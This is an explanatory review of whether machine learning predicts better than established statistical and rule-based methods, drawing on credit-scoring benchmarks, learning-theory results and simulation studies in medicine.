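# Does machine learning beat established statistical and rule-based methods? The evidence and the conditions

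## What is being compared and what counts as an advantage

In machine learning, a computer works out from past examples how to predict or decide something, instead of following a procedure that a person wrote. Since the 1980s it has spread into fields that already had working methods, such as banks' scoring formulas for loan applicants, weather services' simulations of the atmosphere, and retailers' equations for forecasting sales. Whether it predicts better than the older methods varies a good deal from field to field. Some of the disagreement is only about words, because people define "machine learning" and "better" differently.

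The established methods are hand-specified, meaning that people write down their form in advance. A rule-based method follows if-then rules or scoring formulas that experts wrote. In a fixed-form statistical model, an analyst chooses the equation and estimates only its few coefficients from data. A physics simulation uses physical laws to compute how a system will develop, as weather services do for air, heat and moisture. A learned model, by contrast, gets most of its form from data, including which combinations of variables matter and sometimes the variables themselves.

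### One loan, four methods

Suppose a lender has a table of past loans, with a row for each borrower, columns for income, late payments and so on, and a last column recording whether the borrower defaulted. Statisticians call data in this shape tabular data. The lender wants the probability that a new applicant will default. (No physical law governs repayment, so simulation has no counterpart here.)

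The oldest way to decide who gets a loan is an expert scorecard. Credit officers decide from experience which facts count and how many points each is worth, and the lender approves applicants whose total is high enough. Modern scorecards work the same way, but their points usually come from data. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) describes one built from public data on 150,000 borrowers. Having no payment 30 to 59 days late adds 8 points, one such payment subtracts 14, and two or more subtract 29. A monthly income above 10,000 adds 5 points, and one below 3,000 subtracts 3. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment. An applicant who earns 12,000 and has no late payments therefore scores 30 points more than an otherwise identical applicant who earns 2,500 and has one, and has about 2.8 times the odds of repaying.

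Behind such points lies a logistic regression, the standard fixed-form model for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the applicant's variables. Fitting picks the values of b and the w's that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. A straight line describes the effect of income badly, so analysts first cut income into bands. They give each band a "weight of evidence" by dividing the share of all repayers who fall in the band by the share of all defaulters who do, then taking the logarithm. In one early version of the income bands, the lowest held about 13% of the repayers and 18% of the defaulters, which gives −0.30. Much of an analyst's skill lies in choosing these bands.

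The equation is limited because it adds up its terms. In a conventional scorecard, the evidence value of a band does not depend on the rest of the applicant's record (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026). Heavy use of a credit card lowers the score by the same number of points for someone with a spotless twenty-year history as for someone with two missed payments, unless the analyst added a term that combines card use with credit history.

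Gradient-boosted trees drop that restriction. A decision tree splits the borrowers repeatedly on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether they have more than one late payment or use more than 60% of their credit limit, and gives each final group its own prediction. An algorithm searches the data for the splits. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Because a tree can split on credit use within a group already split by late payments, it can capture an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the other, without anyone specifying it in advance.

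A neural network passes the variables through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The middle layers in effect create new variables that nobody defined. A model this flexible can also overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data, which lowers its accuracy on new borrowers.

### Where the line falls

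Methods range from fixed rules to neural networks, with no sharp break between them. Poretschkin and Naeven use a scale because the European Union's AI Act covers systems that "infer" but doesn't settle how much inference is enough. Their levels are fixed rules, regression in which data set only the coefficients, regression in which data also select the variables, trees, and neural networks. Additive models belong between regression and trees because the analyst decides that the effects add up, while the data determine the shape of each variable's curve.

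Pretrained models, also called foundation models, are trained once on a large general dataset and then applied to new tasks. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tables, learned only from artificial tables. For a lender, it takes past loans and new applicants as input and predicts outcomes for the applicants in one pass, with no further fitting.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods, including most of these, on 14 loan-default datasets. Its main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

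| Method | What people fix in advance | What comes from data | Mean AUC in Baesens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scorecard | Variables, bands, points | Nothing | Not tested |
| Logistic regression | Variables and equation | Coefficients | 0.715 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (CatBoost) | Variables, limits on the trees | Splits, interactions | 0.750 |
| Neural network (T2G-Former, the best of its kind) | Variables, layout of layers | Interactions, new internal variables | 0.749 |
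| Pretrained model (TabPFN-3) | Design of the artificial training tables | General patterns from those tables, plus the lender's past loans | 0.764 |

The useful dividing line between hand-specified and learned methods is between additive models and trees. Regression counts as hand-specified even when software picks the variables, because an analyst has still decided how they combine. Trees, networks and pretrained models count as learned. The biostatistician Frank Harrell draws nearly the same line in *Road Map for Choosing Between Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, where statistical models start from the assumption that effects add and machine learning gives that assumption no special status. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as Poretschkin and Naeven's second scorecard, in which a tree algorithm chose the bands. They class it with the trees, but here it counts as hand-specified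 because its score is still a sum that someone decided on beforehand. The classification matters little in this case, since the AUC was 0.852 with the algorithm's bands and 0.850 with the manual ones.

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described a "data modeling" culture, which assumes a formula for how nature produced the data, and an "algorithmic modeling" culture, which treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a method by how well it predicts new cases. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first and thought this had harmed the field. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula are about the formula, and may be wrong if it imitates nature badly. He also doubted that the usual checks would reveal a bad fit. In a seven-variable problem he simulated, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until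 the departure from it was extreme. He thought that accuracy generally requires complicated methods that people cannot easily interpret.

Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company, wrote one of the replies printed with the essay. He agreed that performance on new cases was what counted, but he had a counterexample to the claim about complexity. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights to score borrowers. Hoadley fitted a logistic regression with 162 coefficients to the same data, using 27 borrower characteristics cut into bands. Only one coefficient was statistically significant, so the standard textbook advice would have been to drop most of them, but his "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed the network. This is one dataset, described by an employee of a firm that sells scorecards, and he did not claim that the result would carry over to others. It does show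 that a simple equation can compete with a more complex model when people have put enough work into its variables, so any comparison also has to account for who did that work.

### Five things "better" can mean

Accuracy is the advantage people usually have in mind. In the loan benchmark, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.715 for logistic regression. This means that out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the trees correctly rated the defaulter as the higher risk in about three or four more pairs.

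Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and a model that ranks cases better can be worse calibrated. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, yet Baesens and colleagues found that it predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. For a lender with 10,000 loans, that is about 140 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost's predictions were too high by 1.27 points. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points, partly because ordinary fitting makes its average prediction match the default rate in the training data. TabPFN-3 still had the smallest average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so its probabilities for individual borrowers were better despite the bias. A bank can often remove this kind of bias with a separate correction step.

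A third advantage is the ability to use unstructured input, such as raw images, sound, text or sequences, that has not been turned into variables. A scorecard cannot use a paragraph in which an applicant explains her business until someone has converted it into columns. Breiman met this problem as a consultant in the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its molecular fragments. The records varied in length, and Breiman found standard statistical formulas hard to adapt to them. A decision tree that chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on chemical knowledge reached 95% accuracy. Some modern networks can learn from raw data without such hand-written questions. In credit, Baesens and colleagues see the strength of neural networks mainly in unstructured data, and regard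 boosted trees as the standard choice for accuracy on ordinary tables.

Not needing experts to design the model's inputs also saves labour, which can be an advantage even when accuracy is only equal. In Hoadley's simplified account of Fair, Isaac's work in the 1960s and 1970s, engineers started from 24 numbers per customer (a year of monthly bills and payments), derived hundreds of characteristics, kept about 100, and cut each into about ten bands for each of about ten customer groups. TabPFN-3 got its result with no tuning. The saving may be smaller than it looks, however. Baesens and colleagues list licence fees, computing costs, dependence on an outside supplier, and the work of validating and monitoring the model, all of which remain even when experts no longer have to fit it.

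The last candidate is running speed, which needs to be kept separate from the other four because a faster method doesn't necessarily give a better answer. A learned model trained to imitate a physics simulation may finish in seconds what takes the simulation hours and still be no more accurate than the simulation. Speed and skill can also conflict. A person can add up a scorecard by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes, while TabPFN-3 needs the lender's past loans as input and much more computing. Speed can sometimes improve skill indirectly, since a weather service with computing time to spare can run a larger forecast ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that together express uncertainty. But that gain has to be shown by measuring accuracy or calibration against what actually happened.

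### What a fair test needs

The methods being compared should have the same data, because otherwise a gain from better data can be mistaken for a gain from a better method. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), ordinary logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.8902, XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) 0.8940, and a new kind of logistic regression that used daily account data 0.8996. With month-end data only, the new regression's AUC fell to 0.8920, which was not significantly different from that of ordinary regression, so most of its gain had come from the daily data.

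Data leakage occurs when training includes information that would not be available in real use, such as a column recording that a debt collector had called. It can also occur with pretrained models, because the general collection they were trained on may already contain the test data. Baesens and colleagues found three of their datasets, whole or in reduced form, in the training collections of two of the models, neither of which was among the best performers.

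The baseline, the method a new one has to beat, should get as much care as its challenger. Bradley Efron, another statistician who replied to Breiman, proposed the rule that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into "the dull old standard". Harrell objects that many studies allow only straight-line effects in the regression, and that others run the learned model on poorly chosen default settings. Published advantages have shrunk when someone corrected the baseline. The loan benchmark has a milder form of the baseline problem. The procedure that Baesens and colleagues describe rescales numerical variables for the logistic regression but does not cut them into the bands a bank's analyst would use. The regression's 0.715 is therefore the score of a plain model, and a well-made scorecard might have come closer to the trees.

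Researchers measure performance on held-out data, cases they kept out of training, and these should resemble the cases the model will meet in use. A random tenth of last year's borrowers, for example, may not resemble next year's. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Such shifts are common in lending because economic conditions change and lenders change whom they accept. Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. Hoadley, unusually, had three further test samples, taken one, two and three years later, and his large scorecard beat a smaller, more traditional one on all of them. He also admitted to the common temptation to adjust a model after seeing its test results, which means the test data are no longer fully held out.

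Some predictions cannot be tested on held-out data. In his reply to Breiman, the statistician David Cox gave the example of predicting how cancer rates would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less. The held-out cases would all come from before the change. Cox thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Finally, the measure should match the decision. AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, so it suits a lender who will approve the safest thousand. It doesn't show how much money to set aside for losses, which depends on calibration. It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Baesens and colleagues treated AUC differences within 0.01 as negligible, and on that basis estimated a 0.57 probability that TabPFN-3 was practically better than CatBoost and a 0.43 probability that there was no practical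 difference. In fraud control, Hoadley wrote, staff might have time to investigate only 0.5% of transactions, so the relevant measure is the money saved by flagging those. The score with the fewest classification errors on the test sample won't necessarily save the most.

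## Theory: when letting data choose the formula should help

A fair test measures a method's error. Learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from data, separates that error by cause, which explains when a learned model should beat a hand-specified one.

No method can eliminate all prediction error. Of two loan applicants with identical forms, one may default and the other repay, so even someone who knew the true probability of default for every form would mispredict some loans. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this irreducible noise from errors in measuring the inputs or the outcome, which better records can reduce whichever model is used.

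The rest depends on the method, which always picks its prediction rule from some set of candidates. For an additive logistic regression the set contains every weighted sum of the chosen variables, and for a decision tree of depth two it contains every tree with two levels of splits. Approximation error is the gap between the best rule in the set and the best rule possible. Estimation error is the gap between the rule that a limited sample leads to and the best one in the set. (*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that these two resemble the better-known pair "bias" and "variance" without being identical to them.) Together:

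expected error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

Choosing from a larger set of formulas usually reduces approximation error but increases estimation error. Machine learning methods mostly choose from larger sets than established methods do, so they should predict better when they reduce approximation error by more than they increase estimation error.

### An outcome that no sum can describe

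Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". Each condition holds in half of all cases, independently of the other.

| A | B | Outcome | Additive regression | Depth-two tree | Regression with product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |
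| yes | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |

Additive logistic regression sets the log-odds of the outcome to b + w₁A + w₂B, where A and B are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The log-odds in the first and last rows then add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do those in the two middle rows. To get every row right, the model would need the first total to be negative and the second positive, which is impossible because they are equal. Half of the cases with A have the outcome, and so do half of the cases without it, so knowing A alone does not help predict the outcome. The same is true of B. The best fit therefore gives both a weight of zero and predicts a probability of 0.50 for everyone. More data would not help, because the whole shortfall is approximation error.

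A depth-two tree splits on A and then on B within each branch. Each of the four resulting groups has only one outcome, so the predictions are perfect. But most tree programs choose one split at a time, and splitting on A or B alone does not improve the predictions. In a real sample, small chance imbalances usually make one of these splits look slightly useful, but if the table also has fifty irrelevant columns, the program will probably split on one of those first.

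The regression can also fit this pattern if the analyst adds the product of A and B as a term. With log-odds of −3 + 6A + 6B − 12AB, the four rows have log-odds of −3, 3, 3 and −3, or probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95. Larger coefficients can bring these probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. So the tree has an advantage only over an analyst who doesn't know about the interaction.

Such an analyst may get no warning either, because a correct model of a coin toss would also predict 0.50 for everyone. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating uncertainty, points out that a biased estimate of the average outcome makes the noise look larger than it is. Here the outcome has no noise, but the additive regression makes it look entirely random.

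### What extra terms cost

One remedy is to add the product of every pair of variables, just in case. Ten variables have 45 pairs, so the model grows from 10 terms to 55, and the analyst has to estimate every coefficient from the same limited sample.

The cost has an exact formula in one clean case. The predictors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the true relationship is linear, and the analyst fits it by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. With p predictors, n cases and noise variance σ², as Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, recounts, the expected squared error on a new case exceeds the noise by

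σ²p / (n − p − 1)

If new cases had exactly the predictor values of the old ones, the error from estimating the coefficients would be only σ²p/n. The error is larger because new cases have different values, some of them far from any in the sample. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) analyzes this increase in general and splits it into excess bias and excess variance.

Now take 55 independent normal predictors and noise with variance 1. One analyst uses all 55. Another uses only 10 and leaves out 45 that together contribute a signal with variance 0.1. The second analyst pays that 0.1 on every prediction, forever. The missing signal also acts as additional noise while the 10 coefficients are being fitted, so σ² rises to 1.1. The two excess errors are:

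- 55 predictors: 55 / (n − 56)
- 10 predictors: 0.1 + 11 / (n − 11)

| Cases (n) | Excess error, 10 predictors | Excess error, 55 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.224 | 1.250 |
| 200 | 0.158 | 0.382 |
| 506 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 2,000 | 0.106 | 0.028 |

At 200 cases the larger model is clearly worse, even though it is correct and the smaller model omits real interactions. The two tie at 506. For an omitted signal of strength s, the tie comes at n = 56 + 45/s, so if the signal were a tenth as strong (0.01), the larger model would need more than 4,556 cases to do better.

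Products of variables in real data don't follow a normal distribution, but this can reduce the error added by estimating the coefficients only slightly. Mourtada proves that this added error is, on average, at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) whatever the distribution of the predictors. For the larger model at 200 cases, that minimum is still 0.377.

Knowing something about the coefficients can reduce the error from estimating them. Least squares doesn't favor small coefficients over large ones. Mourtada notes that when an analyst has reason to expect small coefficients, another estimator may do better, such as ridge regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero. Learned models have similar constraints. Boosting adds its trees in small steps, and pretrained models start from patterns learned on synthetic tables. The number of coefficients therefore overstates how much error flexibility adds to these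 models, though it may still add some.

### The curse of dimensionality

In both examples the analyst had a short list of possible terms. Often nobody has such a list, and the most anyone will assume is that the outcome varies smoothly with the inputs. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast any method can learn under that assumption alone. If the true function of d variables has b derivatives, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

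n^(−2b/(2b+d))

With b = 2 and one variable, the exponent is −0.8, and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. With ten variables, the exponent is −2/7, and halving the error takes about 11 times as much. With twenty, it takes 64 times as much. If a fixed-form model has the correct equation, its error shrinks like 1/n, so halving it takes only about twice as much data in each of these cases.

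Assuming that a relationship is smooth only lets an analyst generalise to nearby cases, and with many variables almost no cases are nearby. Dividing each variable into ten intervals produces 10 cells for one variable and 10 billion for ten variables. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

Stone's rate limits every method, including neural networks. If the relationship between inputs and outcome were smooth but had no other structure, a learned model with ten inputs would need enormous samples, and a rough hand-written formula might well beat it at any sample size a company or hospital could collect. A learned model can beat Stone's rate only when the relationship has additional structure that the model can exploit without being told what it is.

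### Two kinds of structure that lift the curse

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) covers functions that don't oscillate too much. Such a function can be written as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Barron measured its oscillation by multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results to get a total, C. If C is finite, a neural network with one middle layer of n units can approximate the function with a squared error of order C²/n, however many inputs there are.

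The older alternative is a weighted sum of n ready-made functions, such as polynomials or splines, that people choose before seeing the data. Barron showed that no choice of ready-made functions guarantees an error of smaller order than (1/n)^(2/d) for this class. With ten inputs, halving the error takes twice as many network units but 32 times as many ready-made functions.

In the proofs, the gap arises because exponentially many waves have the same frequency but point in different directions. A fixed list has to include practically all of them, since any one might matter. A network adjusts the direction of each unit to the function it is fitting, so it needs only the waves present in that function. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* adds the error from estimating the network from N cases. The total error is at most of order C√((d/N) log N), so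 halving this bound takes somewhat more than four times the data, at any d.

Barron acknowledged that C itself can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for smooth functions. He listed many kinds of function for which C stays moderate, and argued that scientists and engineers often build their functions by adding, scaling and composing such pieces. He left open whether any algorithm could find the good network in a reasonable time.

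The other kind of structure is composition. A lender might assume that income and debt determine how much an applicant can afford, that past lateness and length of history determine how reliable she is, and that default depends on affordability and reliability. Each step then has only two inputs, although the outcome depends on four. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that for such functions the error of a suitable deep network falls at a rate determined by the number of variables in each step. If every step takes two variables and has two derivatives, the exponent is −2/3 however many inputs the whole function has. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error then takes about 2.8 times the data, compared with 11 times for a function of ten variables that is equally smooth but lacks this structure.

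Schmidt-Hieber also showed that not all flexible methods have this advantage. Wavelets, a standard set of ready-made functions for curve fitting, cannot use this structure. When an outcome depends only on the sum of ten inputs, through an unknown curve with one derivative, halving the error takes roughly 2.8 times as much data with a network and at least 64 times as much with wavelets.

An analyst who knew that only the sum mattered would compute it, fit a curve in one variable, and do as well as the network. Additive models are another special case of composition, and the network again only matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best rate that statisticians already had. The network's advantage in the theorem is that it reaches this rate without anyone having identified the structure.

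The theorem also requires that the network have the right depth and the right number of nonzero weights, and that training come close to the best possible fit. Schmidt-Hieber did not prove that ordinary training comes this close. The theorem's constants may be large, and he suspected that this is why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples.

### Learned features against fixed ones

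Later work studied the training question by comparing networks with kernel methods. A kernel method predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases, using a similarity formula that people choose beforehand. Mathematically, this is a regression on a very long list of fixed features, and training fits only the weights.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives the clearest example. The outcome depends on d inputs only through one weighted sum of them. Half of its variance comes from a quadratic curve in that sum and the other half from a curve of higher degree p. In theory, kernel regression predicts zero everywhere with fewer than about d² cases, and between d² and d^p cases it fits the quadratic half and misses the rest. With 100 inputs and p = 3, it would explain only half the variance from 10,000 cases up to a million. In the experiments,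 two fixed-feature models fitted only the quadratic half, as predicted, while a trained network with 100 hidden units fitted the whole function. Training first found the weighted sum that mattered, leaving a problem in one variable.

Other results show a larger gap. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) reports that when the outcome is a single artificial neuron applied to d inputs, gradient descent learns it from a multiple of d log d cases. Kernel methods whose similarity formula treats all directions alike still have substantial error with d², d³ or any other fixed power of d cases. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) studies an outcome built in two stages, a simple function and then a more complex function of its result. A network can learn the first stage and use it to learn the second, with a number of cases proportional to d.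 A kernel method has to learn both at once and needs on the order of d^k cases, where k reflects the complexity of the combination.

Even kernel methods that adapt their features to the data can fall behind neural networks. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies cases that fall into K clusters, with a different direction in the inputs predicting the outcome in each. Lenders would face something similar if lateness mattered for young borrowers and debt for older ones. A network can devote separate units to separate clusters and needs only a number of cases polynomial in K, whereas the adaptive kernel method in the comparison fails at every polynomial sample size.

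All of these comparisons are with generic features. A bank's scorecard also fits only weights on prepared inputs, but someone who understands borrowers prepared them. The theorems are therefore most relevant to problems in which nobody can name the right features, as with the pixels of a photograph, and much less relevant to tables whose columns experts have been refining for decades.

Most of these theorems also assume a particular distribution of inputs. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removes that assumption. The outcome in its proof is a rule set of the kind experts write, which is true when at least one of m rules applies. Each rule is a list of conditions on its own block of m² yes-or-no variables. Any fixed list of features that can express all such rule sets must have a length exponential in m. A two-layer network learns them under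 every input distribution, in a time whose exponent grows only like m^(2/3) times a squared logarithm.

This settles a question of principle, but the practical gap is harder to see. At m = 1,000, the input would have a billion variables. There m^(2/3) is 100, a tenfold saving, but the squared logarithm is about 48, which more than cancels it. The network's design also gives it some help, because each middle unit receives only one block of variables.

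Barzilai's introduction also mentions a problem on which a hand-written method should easily beat a neural network if the form of the rule is known. It extends the exclusive-or example to many variables, so the outcome depends on whether an odd number of conditions are true within some unknown subset of d conditions. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset efficiently from noise-free examples. Researchers strongly believe that neural networks with standard training cannot do so in a reasonable time.

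### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People often cite one theorem to dismiss the whole comparison. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems on which the first does better as problems on which the second does. The exact statement, in the version of Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, has four ingredients:

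- There are finitely many possible inputs and two possible outcomes.
- The error is the probability of a wrong prediction on inputs that do not occur in the training data.
- The training data leave at least one possible input unseen.
- The average runs over all possible relationships between inputs and outcomes, with equal weight on each.

Under these conditions every learning algorithm has the same expected error, exactly 1/2.

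The exclusive-or table can illustrate the proof on a small scale. Suppose the training data cover the first three rows, with outcomes 0, 1 and 1. The fourth outcome is 0 if the rule is "exactly one" and 1 if it is "at least one". If the two rules get equal weight, any prediction for the fourth row is right half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar example using bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no attributes. Six of the eight possible bowls are in the training data, which leaves four ways to label the other two. Every algorithm gets both bowls right under one labeling, one bowl right under two labelings, and neither right under the remaining one.

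The theorem depends on the equal weighting, which amounts to assuming that the cases someone has seen carry no information about the cases they haven't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described a universe like this as one "in which learning is impossible". Logistic regression and boosted trees would be equally useless in such a universe. Lenders' models do predict defaults on new loans, so the assumption doesn't hold for them.

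In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating equal weight for all possible problems. He adds that knowing real-world problems aren't all equally likely isn't enough to choose between two algorithms, because the uneven distribution could favour either one.

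Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the routine practice of setting aside parts of the data in turn and choosing the method that predicts them best. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, it does no better than choosing the method that predicts them worst. Wolpert thinks the user of an algorithm has to justify the assumption that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has to justify equal weights, or any other probability distribution over possible worlds. Their dispute concerns what anyone can prove before seeing data, and neither side recommends choosing the worst method. Wolpert remarks that the shared faith in out-of-sample tests justifies contests with hidden test data.

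A weaker statement holds without the equal weighting. For every algorithm whose only input is data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So no method is best on every problem, but one common method could still beat another on every problem that people care about. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, makes this point about gradient boosting and neural networks. Its author doubts that many such strict rankings exist but knows of no theoretical reason why they couldn't.

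Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that most standard algorithms use both the data and a set of candidate rules that someone has chosen. Theory can guarantee good performance only relative to that set. In the terms used earlier, theory can bound the estimation error, but the approximation error depends on whether the chosen set suits the problem.

### Whether real problems have the structure

No theorem can show that loan defaults or tomorrow's temperature can be calculated in steps that each use only a few variables. Schmidt-Hieber calls it "conceivable" that many problems on which networks do well have this form, and Barron offered only a plausible argument that people tend to build functions this way. The success of networks on images and speech is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it.

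*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) described mixed evidence from real data. On various datasets, researchers had replaced networks with suitable kernels and lost little accuracy, which the separation theorems would not suggest. At least two studies found a larger gap for convolutional networks, which are designed for images and look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. People had built part of the structure into these networks themselves.

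Most of these results describe how error shrinks as data grow but leave out the constants, so they don't give the sample size at which a more flexible method becomes better. The least-squares example does give one, 56 + 45/s, but using it requires knowing s, the strength of the signal that the smaller model omits. A lender with 2,000 past loans who finds boosted trees no better than regression can't tell from that result whether default involves no useful interactions or whether 2,000 loans are too few to estimate them.

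## Simulations in which the true process is known

In a simulation, a researcher chooses a formula for the probability of the outcome, draws thousands of cases from it, trains each method on a sample, and measures its error on fresh cases. Because she knows the formula, she knows the best score any method could reach, and she can tell whether a pattern is absent or the sample is too small to show it. She can change one thing at a time, such as the sample size, and repeat the simulation hundreds of times so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky sample. No pretrained model can have seen the test cases, because they did not exist until she ran the program.

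The choice of process may bias a simulation toward one method, because data drawn from a logistic regression suit logistic regression. Some researchers get around this by using each method in turn to generate the data.

### How many cases each method needs

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, started with three groups of real patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each group between 6 and 20 times, producing 17,000 to 26,000 artificial patients per group. They then fitted five methods to each enlarged group: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the patients), a support vector machine (a kernel method) and a neural network. They treated each fitted model in turn as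 the true process and drew new outcomes from its predicted probabilities. Finally, they trained all five methods on samples of increasing size and tested them on the half of the patients they had set aside.

They measured sample size in events per variable, the number of patients who have the outcome divided by the number of variables. For example, if 5% of the lender's 2,000 borrowers defaulted, a model with ten variables would have ten events per variable.

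Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable. The other methods needed more, and van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that forests, support vector machines and neural networks may need over ten times as many as regression. They also measured "optimism", the AUC on the training sample minus the AUC on the patients set aside. In the brain injury data, regression's optimism fell below 0.01 at 18 to 23 events per variable. The forest's optimism fell below 0.01 only when a forest had generated the outcomes, at 163 events per variable in the brain injury data and 850 in the cancer data.

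With the largest training samples, the AUCs in the brain injury data show how much the choice of process matters:

| Method fitted | Regression generated the outcomes | Network generated the outcomes | Forest generated the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.817 |
| Neural network | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.828 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.988 |

Van der Ploeg and colleagues call this pattern a "home advantage". The copying probably also contributed to the 0.988. Copies of the same patient fell into both halves of the data, so a forest could learn about individual patients and then be tested on them, which doesn't happen with new patients. The researchers also used mostly default settings, and they report that the three groups contained little of the curvature that flexible methods are good at finding.

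Optimism is a particularly poor measure of performance for random forests. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) generated outcomes from 48 logistic formulas and trained forests on 200 or 4,000 cases, with two settings for tree size. They drew 1,000 training sets for each of the 192 resulting scenarios. In most scenarios the training AUC was between 0.97 and 1, yet on 100,000 new cases the median forest's AUC was only 0.025 below that of the true formula.

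This happens because of how a forest handles its own training cases. Each case is in about 63% of the resamples, and a fully grown tree puts it in a tiny final group made up largely of itself, so most of the trees return its known outcome. On a map of the forest's predictions, a spike of high probability surrounds every training event. Where events cluster, the spikes merge into a region of real risk. An isolated spike is mostly harmless because a new patient rarely falls in exactly the same place. But forests with a training AUC of 0.99 or more lost a median of 0.036 on new cases, against 0.013 for the rest, and Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees when the goal is a probability. Optimism therefore overstates how much data a forest needs, but van der Ploeg's learning curves on new patients don't depend on optimism, and regression settled fastest in those too.

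Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), in *Predictive performance of machine and statistical learning methods*, repeated the rotating design without duplicating patient records. They used records of patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack or heart failure, training on about 9,500 heart attack patients and 8,200 heart failure patients from 1999 to 2001 and testing on patients from 2004 and 2005. The heart attack data had 33 variables and the heart failure data had 28, giving about 56 and 96 deaths per variable. Six methods served in turn as the true process: logistic regression, two versions of regression that shrink the coefficients, boosted trees, random forests and bagged trees (a forest in which every split may use every variable). They tuned the learned models and let the ordinary regression fit a curve for each continuous variable.

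No method was always best, but ordinary regression and boosted trees did best on most of the eight measures. Regression was often close to the best method even when trees had generated the outcomes. Those outcomes included whatever interactions the trees had fitted in the data on real deaths, so the interactions were probably weak. Bagged trees did poorly even on data that bagged trees had generated, so a method can match the form of the true process and still perform worse than one that estimates it more efficiently.

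### Simulations by people with a method to promote

Many medical studies predict whether and when something happens, and some patients' records end before the event. The standard fixed-form model for such data is the Cox model. It multiplies a baseline risk, which may change over time, by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of the patient's variables. In its basic form, it assumes proportional hazards, meaning that if one patient's risk is twice another's today, it will still be twice the other's next year.

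*A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning approaches* (Smith, Sweeting and colleagues, 2022) found only ten eligible studies published between 2000 and 2020. In six, the researchers were testing a method they had developed, and they almost always reported that it did as well as or better than the others. Nine studies included the ordinary Cox model, which beat or matched every other method when hazards were proportional. In the five studies that also simulated non-proportional hazards, some other method beat it on at least one measure.

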